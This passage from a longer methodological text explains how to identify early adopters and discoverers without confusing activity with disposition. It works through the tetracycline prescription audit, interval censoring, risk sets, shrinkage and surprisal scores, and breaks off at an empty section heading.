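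Dividing by activity didn't remove its effect from every comparison. Sha and colleagues scored each user who uploaded photos by the share of those photos that became trends, and defined trend makers as the 140 users who scored above zero. Trend makers who uploaded fewer photos per day and covered fewer categories had higher scores, from which they conclude that successful makers stay focused.

The same result could arise by chance from how the makers were selected. Suppose every photo has a 5% chance of becoming a trend. A maker who uploaded only one photo must score 100%, since anyone whose only photo failed isn't a maker. The average score would be about 12% among makers with ten photos and about 5% among those with fifty. A maker with one photo has also covered only one category, so the focus of the successful makers may be partly a side effect of how little they uploaded.

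### What to measure for each use

Whether to remove activity depends on how somebody will use the result.

| Use | What to measure | What to do with activity |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning, or a forecast of first sales | Adoption time by the calendar | Leave it in |
| A claim about who is more disposed to adopt | Adoption probability per action | Remove it by counting opportunities |
| Choosing whom to give a product or message first | Adoptions that the agent causes in others | Count the reach it provides, but not adoptions that would have happened anyway |

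Busy agents are useful for early warning. In the example population of 100 heavy and 900 light agents, someone who monitors all the heavy agents has a 53% chance of watching the first adopter, compared with 5% for someone who monitors 100 light agents. But the heavy agents also take 53% of all the actions, so if the work of monitoring comes from reading each action, watching them is no more efficient than watching anyone else.

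Claims about disposition require more caution, even after an analyst has counted opportunities. Steenkamp and Gielens (2003) surveyed more than 3,500 consumers and tracked their first purchases of 239 new packaged goods. How much a consumer's personal characteristics affected the chance of trying a product depended on the type of product and how the company marketed it. Burgers found that people who decided independently about computers were not especially likely to do so about movies or restaurants, with correlations of about 0.1. But the correlation between movies and restaurants was 0.55, so some dispositions may extend across similar products. If a customer is quick to try new coffees, an analyst has some reason to expect the same with teas, but not much with phones.

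Seeding means giving a behavior to selected agents in the hope that others will copy it. The busiest agents, who are the natural choice, would soon have adopted the behavior anyway. In the example population, seeding brings adoption forward by about 10 days for a heavy agent and about 100 days for a light one. The heavy agent acts ten times as often, so in both cases the seed adds about 100 actions that show the behavior, assuming that agents keep using it once they adopt.

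The heavy agent's extra actions come much sooner, which matters in a short campaign. Over the first ten days, seeding a heavy agent adds about 63 actions that show the behavior, compared with about 10 for a light agent. These actions are only chances to influence people, who may not respond.

Du and Kamakura (2011), in *Measuring Contagion in the Diffusion of Consumer Packaged Goods*, tried to separate a household's own tendency to try new products from the influence of its neighbors. They tracked the same 5,912 households across 67 new products over 124 weeks, which allowed them to estimate each household's baseline tendency. They then tested whether a household became more likely to try a product when more of its nearest neighbors had recently bought it, and found statistically significant evidence of this for 33 to 40 of the products.

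A baseline estimated this way can reflect both how often a household shops and how ready it is to try things on each trip. That would be a serious flaw in a study of disposition, but it matters less for seeding, where the analyst mainly needs to know what would have happened without the seed.

### Correcting too much

Adjusting for activity can also remove part of a real effect. For example, if a coffee enthusiast buys ten coffees a week, with a 2% chance of switching to oat milk at each purchase, and a casual drinker buys two a week, with a 1% chance, the enthusiast takes 5 weeks to switch on average and the casual drinker takes 50. Of this tenfold difference, a factor of five comes from buying more often, which the adjustment would remove, and a factor of two comes from being more likely to switch at each purchase.

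If the enthusiast buys more coffee *because* of an interest in coffee, that interest causes the whole tenfold difference. An analyst who adjusts for purchases will find only the twofold part. That figure correctly measures how much interest increases people's readiness to switch at each purchase, but it greatly understates how much sooner interest leads them to switch.

The same adjustment would be right for both questions if the frequent buyer had no special interest in coffee and just worked upstairs from the café. The loyalty card shows ten coffees a week whether the customer is especially interested in coffee or just works nearby. Telling these cases apart requires other evidence, such as a survey taken before the launch or a record of what customers buy after they change offices. Burgers assumes that going to the movies makes people more interested in movies, but a single survey cannot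 show which came first. On some platforms, activity is also correlated with a member's status, so adjusting for one can remove part of the other.

It therefore helps to adjust for opportunities directly instead of for everything that goes with them. Rose and Joskow did this in their correction and still allowed size to have its own effect. If they had compared only utilities of equal size, they would also have removed any advantage of having in-house engineers. In the 1988 version of their study, they also report that conventional models understated the effects of ownership and costs by a factor of two to four, but in the abstract of the 1990 version they give at most a factor of two.

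A different error arises when adoption changes activity. Suppose Ana and Ben each buy ten coffees a month when the café introduces oat milk. Ana first orders it with her tenth coffee, at the end of the first month, and Ben with his sixtieth, at the end of the sixth. Each likes it enough to buy thirty coffees a month from then on.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Coffees up to the first with oat milk | 10 | 60 |
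| Coffees in the whole year | 340 | 240 |
| Adoptions per 100 coffees, counting up to adoption | 10 | 1.7 |
| Adoptions per 100 coffees, counting the whole year | 0.29 | 0.42 |

If the analyst counts only the coffees that could have been each customer's first with oat milk, Ana was six times as ready to switch as Ben. If the analyst divides by the year's total instead, Ben appears about 40% readier than Ana. Because Ana switched early, she had more months of heavy buying afterward, and dividing by the total counts those months as reluctance to switch. The error would remain with a thousand customers like each of them, because it isn't due to chance.

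Tanusondjaja and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how much people bought before each launch, when the new brand could not yet have affected their purchases. Researchers who study new drugs can similarly adjust for how much each physician prescribed beforehand. Sha and colleagues, however, measured daily votes over the whole record, so a user who voted for a trend early and only then began voting often would also count as a busy spotter.

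But activity from before the launch can go out of date. A customer who starts working from home in April may have far fewer chances to try oat milk than their February purchases suggest. If each action is a separate chance to adopt, the analyst can avoid both problems by counting each agent's opportunities from the launch up to its own adoption. For a customer who never orders oat milk, the analyst counts every suitable coffee from the launch until the record ends.

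## Building the record: who is observed, how often, and from when

An analyst can count opportunities up to adoption only if the recorded adoption date is correct. Many records cover only some days or posts, so they are more likely to capture a behavior in agents who do it often than in those who do it occasionally. Two agents can therefore adopt a behavior on the same day but have recorded adoption dates months apart.

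This problem affects one of the best-known studies of diffusion. In the mid-1950s, James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel investigated why some doctors in four Illinois cities started prescribing tetracycline, a new antibiotic, sooner than others. Researchers often cite their book, *Medical Innovation* (1966), as evidence that doctors influence one another, but *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) attributes the pattern of adoption to the manufacturer's marketing.

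### The pharmacy audit

Coleman and colleagues interviewed the doctors and audited the pharmacies that filled most of their prescriptions. The audit covered three consecutive days about once a month, on varying days of the week but never on Sundays or holidays. *Social Contagion and Innovation* (Burt 1987), a reanalysis of the data, reports 17 audited periods with an average interval of 28.5 days between them. A doctor's adoption date is the first audited period that included a tetracycline prescription from that doctor.

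The audit therefore covered 51 days, or about one day in ten. Of the 130 doctors in the sample, 109 received an adoption date. The audit found prescriptions from another 16, but none for tetracycline. It found no prescriptions at all from the remaining five.

Burt considers these dates much more reliable than doctors' memories, but acknowledges that the audit could miss prescriptions. A doctor may therefore have started prescribing tetracycline earlier than the recorded date, but not later. Burt argues that the 16 doctors without a tetracycline prescription ran "the same risk of being missed" as everyone else, so it is more likely that they adopted after the study ended, or never did, than that the audit missed their prescriptions.

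The audit covered the same days for every doctor, but doctors who prescribed tetracycline more often were more likely to appear in it. Suppose two doctors begin prescribing the drug on the same day, one writing a prescription once a day on average and the other once every ten days, both at random moments. In a three-day period, the frequent prescriber writes an average of 3 tetracycline prescriptions and the occasional prescriber 0.3. The chance of writing at least one, and so of appearing in the audit, is 1 − exp(−3), or 95%, for the frequent prescriber and 1 − exp(−0.3), or 26%, for the occasional one.

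A doctor who has a chance *d* of appearing in each period takes 1/*d* periods on average to appear for the first time, which is 1.05 periods for the frequent prescriber and 3.9 for the occasional one. Since the periods are 28.5 days apart, the recorded dates differ by about 80 days on average. The occasional prescriber gets the later date 73% of the time and the earlier one about 1%.

| Tetracycline prescriptions | Chance of appearing in an audited period | Average number of periods until the doctor appears | Average delay caused by missed periods |
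|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 95% | 1.05 | 1.5 days |
| One every 3 days | 63% | 1.6 | 17 days |
| One every 10 days | 26% | 3.9 | 81 days |
| One every 30 days | 10% | 10.5 | 271 days |

(The averages assume that the audits continue for as long as it takes to find the doctor.)

Unlike the effects of per-action adoption and delayed display, this gap exists only in the record. The two doctors wrote their first prescriptions on the same day, and a complete record would have shown it. Even a monthly record of only whether each doctor had prescribed the drug would have detected the occasional prescriber in about 94% of months. Spreading the same number of audited days evenly through the month would not have helped, since the average gap would have been about 85 days.

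The audit also missed pharmacies that filled a minority of the prescriptions. If half of the occasional prescriber's patients used those pharmacies, the prescriber's chance of appearing in a given period would drop from 26% to 14%.

Burt's conclusion about the 16 doctors is probably right for most of them, although the argument for it is wrong. The audit had only a 0.6% chance of missing a doctor who prescribed tetracycline every ten days throughout all 17 periods. That chance rises to 18% for a doctor who prescribed it once a month, and to 45% if that doctor started with only eight periods left. The interviews can be used to check for missed adopters, because each doctor was asked whether they had ever used the drug. A doctor who said yes but had no tetracycline prescription in the audit before the interview was probably an adopter the audit had missed.

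The dates of the other 109 doctors are a bigger concern. Burt reports that doctors who remembered a visit from a drug salesman adopted 2.5 months earlier than those who did not, and that younger doctors adopted 3.5 months earlier than older ones. An 80-day gap is about as large as these differences. The audit could produce an entire difference of this size only if one group prescribed the drug many times as often as the other. But doctors who prescribed it every two days would still appear to have adopted about a month earlier than doctors who prescribed it every five.

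Van den Bulte and Lilien found another difference that could partly come from the audit. In any given month, doctors with a chief or honorary position at their hospital had about 60% lower odds of a first recorded prescription than other doctors. The researchers had expected these doctors to adopt later because they were less involved in everyday practice. Less practice would have given them fewer occasions to prescribe the drug, and it would also have lengthened the delay between their adopting the drug and a prescription appearing in the audit.

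The season may also have affected when adopters entered the record. Recorded adoption slowed in July and August 1954, and Van den Bulte and Lilien suggest that doctors needed fewer antibiotics in the summer, when infections spread less. Fewer prescriptions would also have made existing users harder to find, so some doctors who first appeared in the record that autumn may have started in the spring.

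### Recording an interval instead of a date

The audit gives only a latest possible date for each adoption, so the data are censored. The remedy, called *interval censoring*, is to record both the last period in which the analyst can rule out adoption and the first period in which the behavior appears.

If one observation is enough to tell whether someone has adopted a behavior, the adoption date falls between the last observation without the behavior and the first one with it. For example, if an inspector visits a farm every month and first sees hybrid corn in June, the farmer planted it between the May and June visits. But a doctor who writes no tetracycline prescriptions for three days may already have adopted the drug. Those three days are strong evidence against adoption if the doctor would use the drug daily, but weak evidence if the doctor would use it every ten days.

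The frequent prescriber has about a 5% chance of going unseen in one audited period. The occasional prescriber has about the same chance of going unseen for ten periods in a row, so one blank period for the frequent prescriber is as informative as ten for the occasional one.

Suppose that both doctors first appear in the audit in period 8, and that before looking at it we considered every starting period up to then equally likely. The frequent prescriber has a 95% chance of having started in period 7 or 8, compared with 29% for the occasional prescriber. For the occasional prescriber, we would have to go back to period 2 to be 90% sure of including the true starting period.

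As a simple rule, an analyst could rule out adoption by a given period only if someone who had adopted by then, and who prescribed at the same rate, would have had at most a 5% chance of going unseen since. Under this rule, the frequent prescriber adopted between periods 7 and 8. The occasional prescriber's seven blank periods are too few to rule anything out, so that prescriber could have adopted at any time from the drug's release to period 8. The two intervals overlap, so the analyst cannot say who adopted first.

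The rule requires an estimate of how often each doctor would use the drug after adopting it, which can come from how often the doctor appears in later periods. For example, a doctor who appears in four of the ten periods after the first one probably prescribes tetracycline about once every six days. If the doctor tried the drug on a patient or two before using it regularly, though, this estimate may be too high for the first few months, and the true interval would be wider than the calculated one.

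Burt followed the original study in assigning the 16 doctors with no recorded tetracycline prescription to an eighteenth period, just after the audit ended. This treats a doctor who might never have adopted the drug as having adopted it in month 18. An interval with no upper limit better reflects what we know about when these doctors adopted it, if they ever did. Models of the time to adoption can use such intervals directly, without a made-up date.

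Online records can have the same problem. Suppose a platform gives researchers a random tenth of its posts. An account that uses a new word once a day will appear to start nine days late on average, and one that uses it every ten days will appear to start 90 days late. A researcher who ranks accounts by their first use in the sample will be ranking them partly by how often they use the word. Collecting every post from a smaller number of accounts would avoid this, but the researcher would learn nothing about the rest.

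### When to start the clock

A product launch gives everyone the same starting date. The tetracycline audit began with the drug's release in November 1953, so no doctor in the study could have adopted before the record began. A word or a habit usually has no launch date, so researchers often start the record at the first recorded use.

If an analyst starts a city's clock at the first observed adoption, the start date depends on how many agents the analyst observes and how busy they are. In Galesburg, one of the three smaller cities in *Medical Innovation*, no doctor in the sample appeared as an adopter until the third audited period. Tetracycline may have reached Galesburg late, or the small group of doctors sampled may have happened not to prescribe it on the first six audited days. If the analyst starts Galesburg's clock in the third period, a doctor who adopted in the fourth looks like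 a quick adopter, but would look slower if the clock started with the drug's release.

Records that begin after the behavior has started to spread create a larger distortion. Suppose that agents in the example population of 100 heavy and 900 light agents show the behavior in every action once they adopt it. If the record begins 30 days after the launch, about 250 agents will show the behavior on the first recorded day, but only about seven of them will have adopted it that day. The 250 will include 95% of the heavy agents and 17% of the light ones, so an analyst who treats the first recorded use as the adoption time will see a large and very active group of apparent pioneers.

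One solution is to date an adoption only if the record contains earlier actions in which the agent could have shown the behavior but did not. An agent that shows the behavior in its first recorded action may have adopted it then or at any earlier time. If agents show a behavior only occasionally even after adopting it, a few earlier actions without it are weak evidence that the agent had not yet adopted it, just as a blank audit period is weak evidence about an occasional prescriber.

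Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, avoided missing days and missing early adopters. They studied a new drug for a chronic viral infection in San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York, using prescription records for each of the first 17 months after launch. The company gave out no free samples, so they could treat the first recorded prescription as the start of use.

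Agents who arrive after the launch need their own starting dates. In the café example, 10 of the 200 customers at risk in April tried oat milk, a hazard of 5%. Suppose another 100 customers first came in June. If the analyst includes them in April's risk set, the hazard drops to 3.3%, because the analyst is counting them as declining oat milk before they had visited the café. The correct treatment, called *late entry*, adds each customer to the risk set at their first visit.

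With late entry, the analyst can still use the same calendar for everyone, which matters if oat milk becomes more popular over time. A customer who arrives in June is compared with the customers still at risk in June, who are exposed to the same trends. Measuring time from each customer's arrival would instead compare that customer's first week with the first week of someone who arrived in March, when hardly anyone was drinking oat milk.

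Some people also join because of the behavior. A customer who starts coming to the café for its oat milk will order it on the first visit, and a few such customers could make newcomers in general look very ready to adopt. An analyst studying how existing customers change their habits can exclude first-visit adoptions or report them separately.

The interviewers for *Medical Innovation* asked how long each doctor had practiced in the community, and one possible answer was a year or less. Since the fieldwork ended in late 1954, some doctors who gave that answer may have moved there after tetracycline's release. A doctor who arrived in May 1954 and prescribed the drug the same week would have an adoption date of about period 7, near the average for the whole sample.

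### Who could have adopted

Iyengar and colleagues' risk set contained only doctors who had prescribed at least one of two older drugs for the same infection in the two years before the launch. This restriction excludes doctors who never treat the infection and would otherwise appear to have refused the new drug. It also excludes doctors who began treating the infection after the launch, so the results describe only established prescribers.

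A doctor with past prescriptions may no longer practice at the listed address, and two entries on a list may be the same person. When Iyengar and colleagues mailed a survey to the 832 doctors on their lists, the post office returned 201 of the letters. In Los Angeles and New York, some names appeared twice with different addresses. If a doctor's prescriptions were split evenly between two entries, the analyst would see two light prescribers instead of one heavy one, and at least one would tend to have a late adoption date. People with several accounts on a platform create the same problem. Merging different people's accounts creates the opposite problem, a seemingly busy user who appears to adopt early.

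A dormant account remains on the list but has no more opportunities to adopt. Dormant accounts don't affect an estimate of adoption probability per action, because they add no actions to the count, but they do lower the share of accounts that have adopted by a given date. They also tend to be grouped with light users because they have few posts, which can make light users look more reluctant to adopt than they are.

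Removing every account that has been silent for 90 days could overcorrect. Over any given 90 days, an agent that acts once a week on average will almost never be silent by chance, but one that acts once a month has a 5% chance of being silent, and one that acts every three months has a 37% chance. If the 90 days come after the launch, every agent the rule removes is one that did not adopt in that period, because adopting requires acting. The remaining light users would look readier to adopt than they are. It's safer to decide who is dormant from activity before the launch, or from outside evidence such as a closed account or a returned letter.

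The extreme case is the five doctors with no audited prescriptions, whom both Coleman and colleagues and Burt left out of the analysis of adoption dates. Leaving them out has little effect on an estimate of readiness per prescription, because the audit found no occasions on which they could have chosen tetracycline. Claims about doctors in general are affected more, since the 109 known adopters are 87% of the 125 remaining doctors but 84% of all 130. A single audited prescription for any other drug would have moved one of the five into the group of apparent non-adopters.

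People who read a platform but never post are usually missing from the record, though they may use a new word every day in conversation. An analyst who builds a list from posts cannot include them, and so should describe the results as findings about people who post. A separate list of registered accounts would at least show how many are missing.

Automated accounts can act constantly without any opportunity to adopt. Suppose the analyst includes a weather bot that posts 1,000 temperature readings a day in the group of 100 heavy agents. The bot doubles the group's daily actions but cannot adopt a new slang word. Over the first ten days, the heavy agents would appear to adopt on 0.4% of their actions instead of 1%. The distortion grows over time because the real heavy agents leave the risk set as they adopt, while the bot stays in it.

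Other automated accounts do show the behavior. A program that reposts everything popular will be among the first to use many new words, so it belongs on a list of accounts to watch for early warning, but not in an estimate of how ready people are to adopt new words. If the study is about software agents themselves, automation is no reason to exclude an account, and the only criterion is whether the account could have shown the behavior.

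A label that the platform requires, or a description of what the account does, is better evidence that an account is automated than how much it posts. Dropping the busiest 1% of accounts to remove bots would also remove the busiest people, and would miss bots that post rarely.

### Which measure of activity to use

According to Burt, Coleman and colleagues found that doctors who wrote more tetracycline prescriptions tended to adopt the drug earlier, and they held the number of these prescriptions constant in many of their graphs.

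Burt points out that this measure is flawed because early adopters had more time to write tetracycline prescriptions. A doctor who first appeared in the audit in period 3 could be recorded in 15 periods, counting that one, while a doctor who first appeared in period 13 could be recorded in only five. If both prescribed at the same rate, the early adopter would have about three times as many prescriptions.

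Holding this total constant creates a new bias. Suppose the audit found 30 tetracycline prescriptions from each of the two doctors, but the early adopter wrote two per period and the late adopter wrote six. Comparing doctors with equal totals therefore tends to match light prescribers who adopted early with heavy prescribers who adopted late. This would make it harder to see any tendency for heavy prescribers to adopt early, whether because they had more opportunities or were more enthusiastic.

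Burt instead used the number of house calls and office visits that doctors reported in their interviews. These measure a doctor's opportunities to prescribe the drug and are unlikely to increase just because the doctor has adopted it. Doctors who made more than 15 house calls a week tended to adopt early, as did those with 26 to 100 office visits. After adjusting for four other characteristics, Burt found that doctors with this type of practice adopted 3.3 months earlier than the rest.

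That result suggests that activity mattered, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Burt chose the cutoffs to make the association with adoption as strong as possible, which tends to exaggerate it. Doctors with more than 100 office visits also adopted later than those with a moderate number, which opportunity alone would not predict. Even a perfect measure of opportunities would not show how much of the 3.3 months came from earlier adoption and how much from earlier detection.

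Iyengar and colleagues measured each doctor's activity by counting prescriptions of the two older drugs in the 12 months before the new drug's launch. They also tried counts over the previous six months and two years, and a three-month count that they updated as the study went on. The results were much the same.

An updated count reflects changes in a doctor's practice, but it normally risks including the effects of adoption, since a doctor who switches to the new drug will prescribe the older ones less. Iyengar and colleagues avoided this problem because their analysis dropped each doctor's records after the month of adoption.

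They were less able to avoid it with another measure, the number of patients with the infection each doctor had managed in the past six months. This came from the survey, which they first mailed to doctors in San Francisco two months before the launch, but to those in Los Angeles and New York ten months after it. A doctor in either of those last two cities who had adopted the drug and then begun treating more of these patients would have reported a higher number.

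Rotabi and Kleinberg define two measures for users of online communities. A user's *current activity level* is the number of posts they have written so far, and their *final activity level* is the number they ever write. Both depend on how long the user has been there as well as how often they post. Suppose two users each post five times a day, but one joined two years before a new word appeared and the other joined 20 days before. When the word appears, their current activity levels are 3,650 and 100, even though they have equal opportunities to use it from then on.

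If both keep posting at the same rate for another 100 days and then the record ends, their final activity levels are 4,150 and 600. The ratio is smaller, but these totals now include posts written after each person adopted the word. They also depend on when the record ends and who stopped posting before then. As with Ana's coffee purchases, adopting early can itself raise the total.

A total is reasonable for Rotabi and Kleinberg's purposes because they use activity as a simple proxy for status, and a long history of posting can make someone better known. To measure opportunity, an analyst could divide the number of posts a person wrote before the word appeared by the number of days between their joining and its appearance. Both people in the example would then have a rate of five posts a day. The newer member's rate would be less certain because it is based on 100 posts instead of 3,650,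 and someone who joined the day before the word appeared would have almost no history to measure.

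## Scoring individuals against chance, given how often they act

Once an analyst has counted each individual's opportunities, the simplest way to compare individuals is to divide early adoptions by opportunities. In the Amazon data that Medo and colleagues searched for discoverers, an early adoption means being among the first five users to collect a DVD that later became a hit, and every DVD a user collected counts as an opportunity. A user with 59 early adoptions among 283 DVDs has a ratio of 21%, and one with 8 among 1,000 has a ratio of 0.8%.

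Dividing a user's early finds by their total DVDs removes the advantage of busy users on average, but a user with one DVD can only score 0% or 100%. If every DVD has a 0.5% chance of being an early find, about 500 of every 100,000 such users would score 100% by luck and rank above the user with 59 early finds. The average user in the Amazon data collected only 1.8 DVDs, so users with one or two would fill the top of the list.

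Setting a minimum number of actions doesn't solve the problem, because users who barely meet it can still score high by luck. With a minimum of 20, a user with 2 early finds in 20 DVDs scores 10%, and about 45 in every 10,000 users with 20 DVDs would score at least that high by luck.

The ratio is even less reliable when it comes from a single behavior. If each agent has a 1% chance of adopting per action, and the analyst estimates that chance as one divided by the number of actions up to and including adoption, the estimates average 4.7%. The average is too high because the few agents that adopt almost immediately get very high estimates. Adding up adoptions and opportunities over many behaviors before dividing greatly reduces this bias.

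### Pulling ratios toward the average

*Shrinkage* moves each agent's ratio toward the average for all agents, and moves it furthest when the agent has few actions. For an agent with *d* early finds in *k* actions, a common formula is (*d* + *mp*)/(*k* + *m*), where *p* is the average ratio and *m* is the weight given to the average, measured in actions. With *p* = 0.5% and *m* = 200, this adds one early find and 200 actions to each agent's totals.

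The user whose only DVD was an early find drops from 100% to 1.0%, and the user with 2 early finds in 20 DVDs drops from 10% to 1.4%. The user with 59 in 283 drops only from 21% to 12% and now ranks far above both.

The right value of *m* depends on how much agents really differ. An analyst can estimate it by comparing the spread of the observed ratios with the spread that luck alone would produce. A value of about 200 would be right here if the agents' true chances had a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If agents were nearly identical, *m* should be much larger, which would pull every agent's score close to the average.

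Shrinkage pulls the ratios of light agents strongly toward the average, even for exceptional agents. One user in Medo and colleagues' data made 6 early finds among 12 DVDs, and the formula above would reduce that user's ratio from 50% to 3.3%. Shrinkage can also mislead if light agents differ from heavy ones on average. In that case, it is better to shrink each ratio toward the average for agents with similar activity.

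### Surprisal

Shrinkage estimates how ready an agent is, but an analyst may first want to know whether luck could explain the agent's record. Medo, Mariani and colleagues (2016) address this question with a score called *surprisal* in *Identification and impact of discoverers in online social systems*.

Hits are the most popular 1% of items. In the Amazon data, these are about 762 of 76,205 DVDs, each with at least 127 collectors. Each hit has five early finds, or *discoveries*, for a total of about 3,810 (*D*). People collected DVDs 713,581 times in all (*L*), so the discovery probability, *p* = *D*/*L*, is about 0.5%.

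Under the null hypothesis, this chance is the same for every item and user, so the number of discoveries among a user's *k* items follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *k* tosses of a very unfair coin. The probability of making at least *d* discoveries by luck is

*P* = Σ C(*k*, *n*) *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ⁿ, summed from *n* = *d* to *n* = *k*,

where C(*k*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* items from *k*. Surprisal is −ln *P*. It is zero for a user with no discoveries, and each additional point means that the record is about 2.7 times less likely to be luck's doing.

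The table applies the formula, with *p* = 0.5%, to four users.

| Early finds | DVDs collected | Expected by chance | Probability of doing at least as well | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | 5 | 13% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 5.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.45% | 5.4 |
| 59 | 283 | 1.4 | about 10⁻⁷⁵ | 172 |

The user with 8 early finds ranks well above the user with 2 by raw count, but below by surprisal. The first user has 1,000 DVDs and made only slightly more early finds than expected by chance, while the second has 20 DVDs and made twenty times the expected number.

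(The reports of the top Amazon user don't quite agree. A table in the 2015 preprint credits the user with 59 discoveries in 188 DVDs instead of 283 and puts the probability at 10⁻⁸², while the main text gives 10⁻¹³¹ as the smallest probability in the Amazon data. Luck is out of the question in every version.)

### Allowing for the number of agents

The Amazon data contain 406,275 users, so the highest surprisal among them will be large even if they all have the same chance of making a discovery. A score of 5.4 is therefore less impressive than it would be for a user the analyst had picked in advance. At the usual 5% significance level, anyone with one discovery among ten or fewer DVDs would pass, including every user whose only DVD was a discovery.

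Medo and colleagues set their threshold with a *bootstrap*, which here means repeatedly simulating the null hypothesis. Each simulation keeps every user's real number of items, draws each user's number of discoveries from the binomial distribution, and records the highest surprisal that any user reaches. The threshold is the average of this maximum over 10,000 simulations. It is about 10 for both Amazon and Delicious, the bookmarking site, so neither the user with 2 discoveries in 20 nor the one with 8 in 1,000 passes.

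Anyone above the threshold is a discoverer. Discoverers made up 49 of the Amazon users (0.01%) and 525 of the 107,810 Delicious users (0.49%). When Medo and colleagues applied the same threshold to simulated data, about one user passed by luck, so luck can account for very few of the real discoverers.

In *Discoverers in scientific citation data*, Shi, Kong and colleagues looked for physicists who were among the first to cite papers that later became influential. They used a less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false names on the list. It ranks all *N* agents by *P*, from smallest to largest, and lists everyone up to the last rank *x* at which *P* is no more than 5% × *x*/*N*. In one analysis this picked out 124 of 72,931 authors, of whom about six at most should be on the list by luck.

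Shi and colleagues then repeated the analysis with 500 combinations of settings and kept any author who passed in at least one. This produced around 900 discoverers a year, but the 5% limit no longer applies to the combined list. Real discoverers tend to pass under many combinations, while different authors may pass by luck under each one, so lucky authors can accumulate on the list.

Correcting for luck doesn't make light and heavy users comparable either. The next table shows how many early finds a user needs for a surprisal of at least 10 when the chance of an early find is 0.5% per DVD.

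| DVDs collected | Early finds needed | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | impossible | – |
| 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 6 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 17 | 1.7% |

Suppose two users each have a 2.5% chance of making an early find with each DVD, five times the average. The one who collects 1,000 DVDs has about a 96% chance of passing, while the one who collects 20 has about a 0.14% chance. Activity therefore still affects who gets onto the list, although it no longer gets ordinary users onto it.

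Activity also affects the order of the list. The top Delicious user made 195 discoveries among 3,556 bookmarks, 3.9 times as many as expected by chance. The user in nineteenth place made 21 among 75, about 20 times as many as expected. Surprisal ranks the top user higher because there is more evidence about them, but the nineteenth is probably much better at finding hits. Surprisal is useful for deciding whose record needs an explanation other than luck, and a shrunken ratio for estimating how unusual each of those agents is.

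### Predicting later hits

If discoverers have a lasting trait that sets them apart, their next choices should do well too. Medo and colleagues tested this by scoring users on one stretch of data, then following new items that only one user had collected so far. For Amazon, they scored users over 2,000 days and followed the DVDs for another 300 days. For Delicious, the periods were 300 and 100 days. They averaged the results over 100 such splits.

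By the end, DVDs whose first collector had a surprisal of at least 10 were 10.0 times as popular as those whose first collector had a surprisal of zero. For Delicious bookmarks, the ratio was 6.1.

Luck cannot explain this result, because lucky users would have gone back to choosing ordinary items. But a lasting difference in opportunity could explain part of it. Amazon's Vine program sends some reviewers products before release, so they can be among the first five to review a DVD without having found it themselves. If studios sent out the films they planned to promote most heavily, Vine members' early reviews would also predict later hits. Medo and colleagues report that fewer than 30% of the Amazon discoverers were Vine members and that many members were not discoverers, so the program explains at most part of the result.

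Shi and colleagues' discoverers passed a similar test. Papers first cited by a discoverer averaged 16.7 citations over ten years, compared with 14.4 for papers first cited by a highly cited physicist and 9.85 for all papers with at least one citation. About 2.8% of the discoverers' picks ended up in the most cited 1%, so a discoverer's citation is a useful but weak sign that a paper will rank that high.

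### What counts as an opportunity

Surprisal corrects for how much users collect, which is a proxy for how many chances they had. The Amazon data consist of reviews, and Medo and colleagues counted only those with four or five stars. A user who looked at new releases every morning and bought one a month would have the same opportunity count as someone who visited once a month and bought one each time. The first user had many more chances to catch a DVD while it had fewer than five reviews. Amazon could count those chances from its page-view logs, but outside researchers usually cannot.

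Dropping the lukewarm reviews can also raise a person's ratio. If someone reviews every film on release day and pans the bad ones, only their reviews of the good ones are counted. This is reasonable in a study of taste, but it would exaggerate how often the person's early reviews are of films that become hits.

Medo and colleagues' extreme case is a program that collects every new item immediately. Its score depends heavily on the data. The program would discover every hit, and since hits are 1% of all items, its ratio would be 1%. The average user's ratio is 1% multiplied by five and divided by the average number of collectors per item. On Delicious the average item had 3.8 collectors, so the average ratio is about 1.3%. The program would therefore do slightly worse than chance, and its surprisal would be close to zero.

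Medo and colleagues conclude that being first to everything does not guarantee a high score, provided that the average ratio is above 1%. That condition fails on Amazon, where the average DVD had 9.4 collectors and the average ratio is about 0.5%. A program that was first to collect every DVD would make about twice as many discoveries as chance predicts. Over 76,205 DVDs, that would give it a surprisal of more than 100 and place it among the site's highest-scoring discoverers, even though it used no judgment.

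Shi and colleagues avoid this by counting only early choices as opportunities. They call a citation an *exploration* if it is among a paper's first few (up to five) and comes within a year of publication. They then calculate the share of an author's explorations that were of papers that became highly cited. With the settings that produced 124 discoverers, the average was 7.6%. A program that cited every new paper at once would succeed about 1% of the time, so it would score very low.

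This version is useful for finding people with good judgment about new things, but not people who are quick to adopt them, because an author who constantly cites new papers gets credit only if those papers do unusually well.

### Chances that vary

The binomial formula assumes the chance of a discovery is the same throughout the record. Suppose instead that the chance is 1% in a site's early days and much lower later, so that it averages 0.5%. A user who collected 5,000 items, all in the early days, would make about 50 discoveries with ordinary luck. The formula would predict 25 and give the user a surprisal of about 12, which is above the threshold.

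A user who collected 20 items in the same period would be very unlikely to pass. This kind of mistake affects heavy users most, because with enough actions even a small error in the assumed chance looks like strong evidence. Medo and colleagues checked that discoveries in their data were spread fairly evenly over time. They also suggest dividing the record into periods and calculating a separate discovery probability for each.

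Another assumption is that a user's discoveries are independent. A fan who buys 20 DVDs, including all four films in a series on release day, would have four discoveries and a surprisal of 12.8 if the series became a hit and none of the other 16 purchases was a discovery. If the analyst treats the four purchases as one decision, the fan has one discovery in 17 and a surprisal of 2.5.

*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026), a study of prediction markets, deals with this by randomizing whole events at a time. To test whether a trader is skilled or lucky, it randomizes the direction of the trader's bets and compares the simulated profits with the real ones. It treats bets on "Trump wins" and "Harris loses" as related because they belong to the same event. The results are conditional on the markets each trader chose. A high score could come from following basketball injury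 news closely or, in geopolitical markets, from access to state secrets, so, as with the Vine reviewers, an analyst who has ruled out luck still has to work out what the trader had that others didn't.

### Popularity as a yardstick

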